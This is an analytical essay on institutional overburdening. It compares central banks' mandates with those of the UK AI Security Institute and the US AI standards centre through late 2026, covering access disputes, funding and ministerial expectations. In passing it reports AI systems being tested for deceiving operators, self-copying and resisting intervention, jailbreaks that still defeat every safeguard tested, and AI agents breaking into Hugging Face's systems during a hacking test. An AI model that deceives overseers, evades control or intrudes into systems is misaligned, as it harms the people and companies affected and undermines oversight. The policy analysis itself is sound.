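# Mandates and Public Expectations Beyond an AI Safety Institution's Control

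## What it means to answer for outcomes one cannot control

Many public institutions answer for conditions that they influence but do not control. Voters and governments judge central banks on inflation and jobs, drug regulators on the absence of harmful medicines and, since 2023, a new kind of government body on the safety of artificial intelligence. This can lead to what economists who study central banks call overburdening, which means asking an institution to deliver more than its instruments and resources allow.

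The Bank of England faced this problem in 2026. Its Monetary Policy Committee sets Bank Rate, which influences borrowing costs across the British economy, to meet a 2 per cent inflation target. That year, a war in the Middle East disrupted energy supplies. In early November the committee raised Bank Rate from 3.75 to 4 per cent, with inflation at 3.5 per cent and expected to reach about 5 per cent by mid-2027, mostly because of energy, according to the Bank's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). The Bank had conceded in its July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) that monetary policy cannot influence energy prices. Later in November, oil prices fell by around 10 per cent, and the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told MPs that inflation would peak lower than forecast if prices stayed at that level, as LBC's *Inflation peak will be lower if energy prices stay at recent levels* reported. The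 inflation outlook had worsened and then improved for reasons largely outside the Bank's control.

The Bank does have some influence over inflation. In April, Bailey (2026) said in *Monetary Policy Press Conference* that its job was to keep the energy shock from spreading into prices generally, so that inflation falls back to 2 per cent and stays there. Critics dispute raising interest rates even for that purpose. The economist Josh Ryan-Collins objected in *Higher interest rates won't make oil cheaper* that the Bank itself saw little sign of such spreading, and that a rate rise takes about a year to have its biggest effect, by which time the Bank expected energy prices to be falling. His complaint is about a decision the Bank controlled. Public argument tends to confuse this kind of complaint with the complaint that inflation is above 2 per cent, an outcome the Bank only partly controls.

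### Tasks, tools and results

A mandate is the set of tasks and goals that a law, charter or ministerial decision formally gives an institution. The Bank of England's mandate comes partly from statute and partly from a minister. The Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Treasury to define price stability at least once a year, and in 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, did so in a letter that kept the inflation target at 2 per cent, according to ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target* (2026). An instrument is something an institution can do on its own authority, such as setting an interest rate or publishing a test result.

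An institution's output is what it produces, such as a test, a report or a licence. The outcome is the state of the world that the output is meant to improve. New Zealand wrote this distinction into its Public Finance Act of 1989, and the Office of the Auditor-General's *Glossary* defines outputs as the goods or services that a public body produces and outcomes as their impacts on the community. Easton, in *Outputs Or Outcomes; The Difference Matters*, applies the distinction to what institutions can promise. A minister wants a well-educated population, but a school can promise only that its pupils will reach certain standards, such as in literacy. Similarly, a hospital can promise a number of operations but not better health.

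Easton is cautious about governments holding institutions only to their outputs, because a hospital with a target for operations could do the easy ones and put off the difficult ones, even where the difficult ones would do more for patients. Inflation targeting instead holds the central bank to an outcome. In *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, a 2017 speech, Guy Debelle, then deputy governor of Australia's central bank, explained that central banks could accept this because they believed they had a sizeable influence over inflation, and because the public could check the result almost as it happened. Most of the outcomes on which people judge public bodies lack one or both of those features.

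The Auditor-General's glossary defines accountability more narrowly than everyday usage does, as the process by which an organisation reports on its actions and accepts responsibility for them and their foreseeable consequences. By that definition, the Bank of England must account for its interest-rate decisions but not for a war in the Middle East, which it did not cause. Healey's letter goes further and requires the governor to write an open letter whenever inflation is more than one percentage point above or below target, whatever the cause. The governor must explain why inflation missed the target, what the Bank is doing about it and how long the return to target will take.

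*Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held across a network of audiences. This definition bears on overburdening in two ways. First, audiences can differ, so a bond trader who knows the Bank's mandate and a household that knows only its heating bill may draw opposite conclusions from the same inflation figure. Second, beliefs about capacity can be too generous. An institution with an inflated reputation benefits while outcomes are good but has more to lose when they worsen.

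### Freedom over means and freedom over goals

For a public body, independence means freedom to choose how to pursue a given goal without direction from politicians or the firms it oversees. It does not usually include freedom to choose the goal. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes goal independence from instrument independence. A central bank with goal independence could decide for itself that steady output mattered more than stable prices. A bank with only instrument independence chooses the means. The paper's example is the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, which had its goals set out in a contract with the government and chose how to reach them. A bank required by law to make the money stock grow at a fixed rate would have neither kind of independence.

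Debelle and Fischer wanted politicians to keep the choice of goals because any choice leaves some people worse off. They argued that industrial countries can hold inflation steadier only by accepting longer or deeper recessions, and that a bank shielded from politics is not the best body to strike that balance. In practice, the line between setting goals and deciding how to meet them is less sharp. Claudia Buch noted in a Bundesbank speech, *Central bank independence and the mandate*, that a central bank may have some discretion in clarifying its objectives. The treaty behind the European Central Bank (ECB) sets the goal of maintaining price stability, and the bank's own Governing Council chose the 2 per cent inflation target.

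Neither kind of independence gives an institution control over the outcome. Freedom to use an instrument is of limited help if the instrument is weak. Debelle acknowledged in 2017 that he and Fischer had assumed normal conditions, in which ordinary changes in interest rates were enough, but after the 2008 financial crisis, rates in several countries fell to zero or below. An institution without goal independence also cannot lower its goals to match what its tools can achieve, because someone else sets the goals and may set them too high.

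### Issing's two kinds of overburdening

In *Overburdened Central Banks*, the German economist Otmar Issing (2017) distinguished two ways that demands on an institution can exceed its means. Expectational overburdening arises when people have exaggerated beliefs about what the institution can achieve, and operational overburdening arises when it has too many tasks and responsibilities. A government can remove a task by amending a law, but it cannot change people's beliefs that way.

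People can expect too much of an institution even where it has no assigned task. Issing's example is financial stability, meaning the avoidance of banking crises and market collapses. He wrote that a central bank loses reputation if people think it underestimated or neglected that danger, almost regardless of whether the law gave it any responsibility for financial stability. The ECB's part in the euro crisis is a stronger case. From 2010 it bought the bonds of governments that would otherwise have had to pay much higher interest, and observers widely took this as a kind of guarantee that every member country would stay in the currency. Issing held that a central bank has no mandate for such a role and must not have one. European and German judges rejected the charge that the ECB had exceeded its powers, but he found the economic logic of that result hard to follow. Whether he or the judges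 were right, people had come to expect more of the bank than its written tasks covered.

Tasks can also accumulate while the public expects nothing in particular. Buch described how central banks took on more responsibilities, including financial stability, during a decade of low inflation when most people had little reason to think about them. She borrowed the economist Ricardo Reis's phrase for this, a "capital of inattention". Her speech shows that the tasks grew while the public paid little attention, but not that they exceeded the banks' means. Issing (2021), in *Central Banks*, comes closer to showing this with the ECB's decision to build climate change into its work. The plan required new models, new statistics and estimates of financial institutions' carbon footprints, but the ECB had finite resources and little expertise in the relevant sciences. He counted the decision among the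 burdens that central banks impose on themselves.

An operational overload of this sort can go unnoticed for years, but only while outcomes are good. By the autumn of 2022, when inflation in the euro area was running at up to 10 per cent, 42 per cent of respondents in a European Union survey that Buch cited named rising prices and living costs among the most important issues facing the Union.

### How expectations outgrow control

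Expectations can outgrow an institution's control by several routes, and more than one is usually at work.

- Past success raises the standard for the future. Inflation was low and growth steady in the years before 2008, and Issing thinks it was almost inevitable that people then overrated central banks' power over the economy, although economists still dispute how much of the success was luck.
- Other authorities fail to act, and attention settles on whoever still can. Debelle observed that after the crisis governments made little use of taxes and spending to support demand, so central banks came under pressure to do anything that might help, however small its effect.
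- Politicians pass on responsibility for a problem that no single body can solve. After 2008 central banks received new duties for financial stability, which, as Buch pointed out, also depends on supervisors and on government budgets.
- A name or a launch speech promises an outcome. The phrase "whatever it takes", with which the ECB's president Mario Draghi promised to defend the euro, drove the belief in a guarantee to its extreme, in Issing's account; a body with "safety" in its title makes a quieter promise of the same sort.
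- The public misunderstands what an instrument does. Auditors speak of an expectation gap, the difference between what people think a checking body does and what it does, and a published test of an AI model invites a similar error if readers take it for a certificate that the model is safe.

Institutions are partly responsible for what the public expects of them. Issing wrote in 2021 that central banks were not known for warning against the high expectations placed in them, and that central bankers seemed to enjoy the status. He advised them to announce what monetary policy can achieve and, more importantly, what it cannot.

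### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks, usually without the power to stop a release. The British government founded the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, lists three main functions for these institutes: evaluating AI systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information among governments, companies and researchers. Some of the testing is pre-deployment evaluation, in which an outside body examines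 a model before its public release. The institutes have relied heavily on voluntary commitments by companies for access to the models. The European Union's AI Office does similar technical work, but as a regulator it can also demand information from the firms that provide AI models and impose sanctions on them under the EU's AI Act.

An AI safety institute's outputs therefore affect outcomes less directly than a central bank's do. A rise in Bank Rate makes loans more expensive whether or not borrowers agree with it. A test report makes a model safer only if the developer fixes the fault or delays the release, either by choice or because someone with legal power requires it. The UK institute's original mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, suited this position in one respect, because testing and research can reduce surprise directly, but the word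 "safety" in the institute's name implied a much larger goal.

Measurement is harder too, because nobody publishes a figure for AI safety comparable to the monthly inflation rate. Financial stability is a closer parallel. Buch remarked that if the financial system keeps working, an observer cannot tell good policy from good luck. Similarly, whether an AI disaster occurs in a given year is, by itself, weak evidence of whether an institute did its job.

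### Four answers

Proposals for dealing with overburdening fall into four groups. The first is to keep the mandate narrow, so that the institution answers only for what it has the tools to influence. The second is to expand its powers to match what people expect of it. The third is to divide responsibility among several bodies, each equipped for its part of the task. The fourth is for the institution to keep its current mandate and powers, state in advance what it cannot deliver, and explain when it falls short, as the Bank of England's governor does by open letter. Narrowing the mandate and expanding the powers are opposite approaches, but either can be combined with divided responsibility and a frank account of limits.

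## What governments and the public have asked of AI safety institutes

When the British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it tried to limit what people would expect of the institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, described a body that would not regulate, would not declare any AI system "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Over the next three years ministers and MPs asked more of the institute, but it gained no legal power over AI companies. By contrast, the American government had by late 2026 stopped its own institute from publishing its test results and had made several major decisions about AI models largely without it.

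### The founding paper of 2023

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace he recalled as "surprising even to them", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The government then gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from such advances.

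The department named four subjects for the institute's tests of AI systems:

- misuse, such as whether a system would help someone carry out cybercrime, spread disinformation or acquire weapons;
- harm to society, including discrimination, manipulation, loss of privacy and damage to democracy;
- safeguards, meaning how well the protections on a system hold up when someone attacks them;
- loss of control, such as whether a system can deceive the people operating it, copy itself or adapt to their attempts to intervene.

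The department expected this list to grow as the institute did. It also left the institute free to adjust its activities within its overall mission, similar to the freedom central banks have in choosing how to meet their goals.

The paper gave two reasons why a government should do this work. First, AI companies ran most existing tests themselves, and outsiders could not verify the results. Second, tests that bear on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold. Both are reasons for a government to learn more about AI, but the department left acting on that knowledge largely to others. It wrote that developers had the technical means to reduce the risks and would share information with the institute voluntarily. It also warned that tests might not reveal everything a system could do or prove that its safeguards worked.

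Other passages described a broader purpose. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, wrote that the government was building the institute because it had chosen to shape the development of AI "to ensure public safety and human flourishing for years to come". The department added that the institute would make Britain a global hub for safety research and improve the safety of advanced AI, which would encourage more people and businesses to adopt it. Someone who read only the foreword could reasonably have concluded that the institute's job was to keep the public safe. The statement that it would not take responsibility for release decisions came much later, in a passage about evaluations.

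### The renaming of 2025

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had since taken office, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and his department would deal with bias through other programmes. He also gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, in partnership with the Home Office, and a leading role in testing AI models wherever they came from.

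The founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the subjects for testing, so Kyle had removed part of the institute's original remit. Yet in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release announcing the new name, he said that the institute's work "won't change". Both can be true only if the institute had been doing little on bias.

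Loss of control remained among the risks the institute was expected to work on. Kyle's letter cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility of risks from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The renaming therefore did not limit the institute's work to crime and national defence, although the new name might suggest that it did.

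The institute's remit no longer included bias, but ministers promised larger results from its work. Kyle said in the press release that the renewed focus would ensure that citizens were protected from people who would use AI against Britain's institutions and way of life. The department added that a revitalised institute would raise public confidence in AI, leading more businesses to use it and helping the economy grow. The institute can study how criminals might use a model, but it has much less influence over whether they succeed and very little over economic growth. In Issing's terms, dropping bias slightly eased operational overburdening, while the promises of protection and growth risked adding to expectational overburdening.

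Kyle justified the change partly by what the public wanted. In his letter, he described it as bringing the institute into line with "public expectations", but cited no survey or other evidence of them. He announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference and said it matched what most people would expect of such an institute (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

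Even if he was right about which risks the public wanted scientists to study, his claim did not address whom people would hold responsible for a resulting disaster, which matters more to an institution worried about its reputation. Someone could want the institute to study cyberattacks and still think that AI companies, the police or ministers should prevent them.

Some critics read the change as a move towards the military. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* argued that the government was turning its attention to using advanced AI in defence, and that such systems could threaten national security because they are open to cyberattack. Kyle's list of dangers dealt mainly with criminals and hostile states, whereas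 AI Now asked for scrutiny of the government's own uses of AI, which a body inside a government department is less well placed to provide.

### Growing demands from Parliament and ministers

Members of Parliament soon asked whether the institute should have legal powers. In July, a minister, Clark (2025), replied in the written answer *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October about binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025), in a written answer also titled *AI Security Institute*, described the institute's role as research into the most serious emerging risks. Outside government, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article on the Labour Party news site LabourList, proposed a ban on developing AI that surpasses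 humans and called the institute "well positioned" to enforce it.

When asked about the institute's powers, ministers kept to its research role, but they described its achievements more generously. In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of two years of testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that taking AI seriously meant working alongside companies to find weaknesses in their models and "fix them before they are widely used". The institute relies on the developer to fix any vulnerability it finds. The department added that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations, so the institute was not advising ministers on what to do if a developer refused.

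Another result in the report shows how hard it is to credit the institute with an outcome. Its testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. The institute's work with companies on their safeguards may have contributed, but the companies also had commercial and legal reasons to make their products harder to misuse. Testers still found a way past the protections of every system they tested.

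By the summer of 2026, ministers were citing the institute as evidence that Britain had some control over events. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a government minister telling the House of Lords in June that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to two powerful Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release. The minister said this access had served to identify risks in advance.

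In August the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents run by OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that July during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the government to ask what the incident meant for Britain's approach to AI safety. In the letter, which UK Parliament published, the chair asked how confident ministers were in companies' testing before release and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. These were questions about government policy. The institute could help to answer the question about testing but had no authority to change the commitments.

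MPs also wanted more of the institute's time. In July, the Commons business committee, which was studying how AI affects companies and workers, asked to meet the institute. Its chair, Liam Byrne, complained in September that the committee had waited almost two months for a reply, and that the institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that this was not how Parliament expected public institutions to behave. The delay is weak evidence that the institute had too much to do, because it could have had many causes. But the request and complaint show that committees interested in jobs, as well as those concerned with science or security, now expected the institute to answer to them.

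### Money, staff and access to models

The British institute has far more money than its American counterpart, but published estimates of the gap differ. In November 2026, the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* put the American body's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget. In July, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, had put British funding at almost six times the American level.

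The two ratios use different American budget figures. Transformer counted about $15 million for the year, because it added half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years to the regular $10 million. If Transformer used that figure for its comparison, the two articles imply a British budget of $80 million (eight times $10 million) to $90 million (six times $15 million) a year. This estimate comes from press reports, not official accounts. Transformer also reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as the American one.

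The larger sums in government announcements can overstate an AI safety institute's funding. The British institute cannot count on all of the further £500 million provided in the autumn 2026 Budget. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that money covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as the testing of advanced AI.

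Even with enough funding, the institute cannot get access to a model before release if the developer refuses. Developers had often cooperated. In October 2025, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI described voluntary work with the British and American bodies to test and strengthen the companies' safeguards. Transformer reported that the documents Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, and those OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found. The companies benefited because they could correct the faults that the institute's testers found, but the arrangement lasted only as long as they wanted to take part and their own government let them.

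### The access dispute of autumn 2026

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. The *Financial Times* had also reported that Anthropic had withheld a model, and Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised this with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in the House of Commons the same day. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safe.

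A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that Britain had the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally" and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before the model's public release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The test showed that the institute still had access to some of the most advanced models. The remark about funding did not address Davey's concern, because the institute's budget did not affect whether Anthropic would hand over a model.

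Two weeks later, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with allies, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic had not given the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which the company said was available only to a group of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute could lose early access to both companies' models.

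The official said the request concerned the order of testing and was not a permanent ban. But for an institute that tests models before release, a delay can have the same effect as a refusal. If American officials finish reviewing a model only shortly before its release, British testers have no time to find faults that the developer could still fix. They can test the model afterwards, but by then people are already using it.

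De Zoete acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's latest model. He emphasised that it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra, and that its relationships with companies let it test a range of models representing major advances across the industry. This was a reasonable defence of the institute's general knowledge of AI, since a tester can learn a good deal about where the technology is heading from one company's model. That knowledge is less useful for judging another company's model, which may have different safeguards and faults.

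The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Narayan, according to a *Telegraph* report summarised in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) covered the change on 11 October, 17 days after the request was reported and more than a month after the first reports that Anthropic had withheld a model.

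The institute was independent in choosing its tests, but it could test a model only with the consent of the company and, for several weeks during the dispute, of a foreign government. A minister regained the access through diplomacy, which the institute could not have done itself even with better science or a larger budget.

### The letter of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the government published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. AI companies were increasingly using AI to develop their next models, and the directors wrote that full self-improvement had come much closer in recent months. They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities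 could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quoted them as saying that existing safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The letter closely fits the 2023 mission. The directors told the prime minister about a danger that might otherwise surprise him and said how unsure they were. They could draw on the institute's own measurements, which had shown that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to less than five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control,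 Burnham warns*.

Burnham used the letter to support a much broader programme. He told the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He wanted the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027, when Britain would host its summit. The agreement would be based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He would also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

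He gave the institute three tasks as part of this programme, according to 10 Downing Street:

- It would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.
- It would make its expertise available to other countries, to help ensure that the most advanced AI models were safe.
- It would offer AI companies independent evaluation of their models.

None of these tasks was entirely new. The founding paper had already included testing, better standards for evaluation and the sharing of results with other countries. In 2023 the institute was to support common standards for testing, but now it had a deadline to produce a set that governments could discuss. Helping other countries could take a lot of staff time, depending on how many ask and what they need. Whether the added work overburdens the institute depends on how much of the new money it receives and how many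 staff it can recruit.

The institute can write standards, advise a foreign government and test a model that a company provides, but the outcomes that Burnham attached to these tasks depend on others. Governments would have to adopt the standards, and companies would have to follow them. The American president, Donald Trump, had already dismissed the need for such limits. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and to work with the institute, but did not announce a legal duty to do so. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, told IT Pro that Britain should not need the companies' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

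Public attention was also growing. Burnham told the committee that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become an important political issue since he took office in July. The week before, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take some services offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, and that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months. Government departments and the National Cyber Security Centre are responsible for defending government computers, not the institute. But people who know only that Britain has an AI Security Institute could easily ask why it had not prevented the attack, particularly after ministers said its work would keep them protected.

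### The American centre

The American institute also began as a testing body that relied on voluntary cooperation. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), leading companies agreed under President Joe Biden to share details of their models with the institute, then a new division of the Commerce Department, and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing and transparency. The division is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

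The centre's successive names reflect what each administration wanted from it. "AI Safety Institute" named an outcome, safety. Under Trump, the change to CAISI replaced safety with innovation, a goal of economic policy, and the later change to CAISSI added "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. The later names may have lowered the public's expectations about safety, but the centre's work did not change in the same way. Transformer reported in July 2026, citing two people familiar with the centre's role, that it was still testing and researching advanced models as it had under Biden.

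Its formal responsibilities were broad for a body with about $10 million a year. It managed the voluntary agreements under which companies let it assess their models, tested foreign models, and was supposed to coordinate the work of federal agencies on AI risks. Congress had not written any of these responsibilities into law, so the administration could change or ignore them.

During 2026 the administration repeatedly intervened in how the centre worked. In April it removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reported that this was partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and by November the head of the standards agency was also serving as the centre's acting director. In May the Commerce Department removed a description of the centre's testing agreements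 with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

When publication ended, the centre lost one of its few ways to influence anyone. It could not order a company to correct a fault, but a public report could warn customers and put pressure on the developer. A confidential assessment can still help officials if they take it into account.

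The government's decisions about three powerful models suggest that senior officials often did not. In 2026 the administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department formally made the decision on the Anthropic models, but in Transformer's account the outcome depended on a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and his former AI adviser David Sacks. The centre's leader at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the Anthropic model could do, and his staff appear to have tested it days before it went offline. He later joined technical meetings between Anthropic and the administration. Wiles and Bessent pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access to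 its models, while another White House official argued for terms more favourable to the industry.

Transformer argues for a stronger agency and relies partly on unnamed sources, so its account may understate what the centre contributed in private. It contrasted the several findings from the British institute in the companies' published documents with the absence of any from the American centre, but this is also imperfect evidence because companies choose what to include. Its central point, that no law required federal officials or AI companies to act on the centre's results, does not depend on the unnamed sources.

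In November the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since an agency can gain influence over decisions while losing the freedom to publish results that embarrass decision-makers. When the Associated Press asked about the centre, the White House did not answer specific questions and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group led by the director of national intelligence.

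The American centre also had trouble establishing which of its tasks still mattered to the government. In September Trump had asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary agreement, and his administration had not said how it would check that they did. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting private evaluation firms, whose access the companies can limit. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit concerned with technology and civil rights, asked what role this left for government testing. The British institute, by contrast, has acquired more tasks than its founders described.

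The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards for vehicles, as the Associated Press noted. Testing is the only one of these steps the AI centre can take on its own authority, and only if a company provides the model or has already released it.

The table sets the stated goals of the two bodies beside what they could do at the end of November 2026.

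| Body | Stated goal | Instruments | Powers it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AI Safety Institute until February 2025) | In 2023, to minimise surprise from advances in AI; from 2025, to build scientific evidence on the most serious risks, which ministers linked to protecting citizens and economic growth | Tests of models, with developers' consent before release; safety research; public reports; advice to ministers; from November 2026, proposals for international standards and help to other countries | To demand access to a model; to order a developer to fix a fault; to delay or stop a release; to make regulations |
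| US centre (AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, now CAISSI) | To assess advanced AI models and coordinate federal work on AI risks; its later names add innovation | Tests under voluntary agreements; tests of foreign models; research; briefings for officials | To demand access to a model; to make companies or officials act on its findings; to decide on export controls or releases; since June 2026, to publish its assessments without the administration's approval |

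## The case for a narrow mandate

One response to the growing list of demands on the British AI institute is to shorten it. Supporters of narrow mandates think an unelected body should have one goal, or a few in strict order of priority, with tools strong enough to achieve them, and that elected politicians should keep responsibility for the rest. Most of the evidence comes from central banks, which several of these supporters used to run.

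### Independence in return for one goal

Independent central banks were unusual until about 1990. Issing, a former board member of both the Bundesbank and the ECB, recalled in 2021 that two groups of economists who agreed on little else had opposed independence. Some, such as James Tobin, wanted the central bank inside the government so that it could coordinate interest rates with taxes and spending. Others, such as Milton Friedman, thought central bankers had often been too incompetent to deserve so much discretion. Critics also objected on democratic grounds that voters cannot remove the officials who set interest rates.

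The high inflation of the 1970s changed many minds about central bank independence. Economists who studied it found that countries with more independent central banks had tended to have lower inflation. The Bundesbank, the only truly independent central bank in Europe, had kept West German prices comparatively stable. When European governments planned a common currency, Germany therefore insisted that the new central bank be independent, and the others agreed, some reluctantly. Britain followed in May 1997. The Chancellor, Gordon Brown, said the old arrangements had encouraged short booms and higher inflation, followed by recession.

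In Issing's account, politicians gave up this power on the understanding that central banks would have "a clear and limited mandate". He quoted a German constitutional lawyer who defended the Bundesbank's independence on the grounds that the constitution authorised it, that it was limited and that ordinary legislation could revoke it at any time. A central bank that takes on more work therefore weakens the case for its independence, even if it does the work well.

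New Zealand is the standard example of what a single goal can achieve. Before its reforms, inflation exceeded 10 per cent a year for almost a decade. In *Is monetary policy overburdened?*, the MIT economist Orphanides (2013) quoted Don Brash, who ran the country's central bank after the change. Brash attributed the inflation to the old law, which required the bank to consider inflation, employment, "growth, motherhood, and a range of other good things". The bank then pioneered inflation targeting, which Orphanides defined as putting price stability first and pursuing other goals only as far as they do not endanger it in the medium term. The ECB's treaty has the same order of priorities.

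American law gives the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, the goals of maximum employment and stable prices without ranking them. Orphanides argued that the Fed nevertheless succeeded after 1979 because its chairmen, Paul Volcker and then Alan Greenspan, acted as if price stability came first. Volcker called the dual mandate "operationally confusing and ultimately illusory". He said that the Fed had one basic instrument, control over the money supply, and that if it tried to do too much and lost sight of inflation, it would miss its other goals as well.

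The historian Niall Ferguson, commenting on Orphanides's paper, doubted that the Fed had mainly targeted inflation after 1987. He also thought it impossible to separate the rise of inflation targeting from the rise of independence, which is a serious problem for the historical argument. New Zealand's central bank gained a clear goal and the freedom to pursue it at about the same time, so its record cannot show which of them reduced inflation. The studies that persuaded governments in the 1990s compared central banks by how independent they were, not by how many goals they had. Even the correlation between independence and low inflation may have another cause, since a public that strongly dislikes inflation might support both an independent bank and the policies that keep prices stable.

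### How the burden grew

Expectations of central banks had already risen during the Great Moderation, the calm years before 2008. Bean (2013), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote in *Discussion of “Is Monetary Policy Overburdened?”* that central bankers were to a degree victims of their own success.

During the financial crisis, central banks cut interest rates almost to zero and lent to banks on an unprecedented scale. Issing, Orphanides and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, credited them with preventing a much deeper collapse. Orphanides also saw the rescue as an argument for narrow mandates, because years of attention to inflation had made central banks credible enough to take drastic action without raising many doubts about their commitment to stable prices.

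The rescue did not satisfy people for long. Six years after the first financial turmoil of 2007, output in the United States, the euro area, Japan and Britain was still well below its earlier trend. Unemployment exceeded 25 per cent in Spain and Greece, and youth unemployment exceeded 50 per cent in both. *When the future becomes today*, the opening chapter of the BIS's 2016 annual report, described how the public had come to expect central banks to manage the economy, restore full employment and strong growth, keep prices stable and make the financial system safe. The BIS called this "a tall order" that central banks could not deliver alone, and warned that these expectations were putting their reputation and independence at risk.

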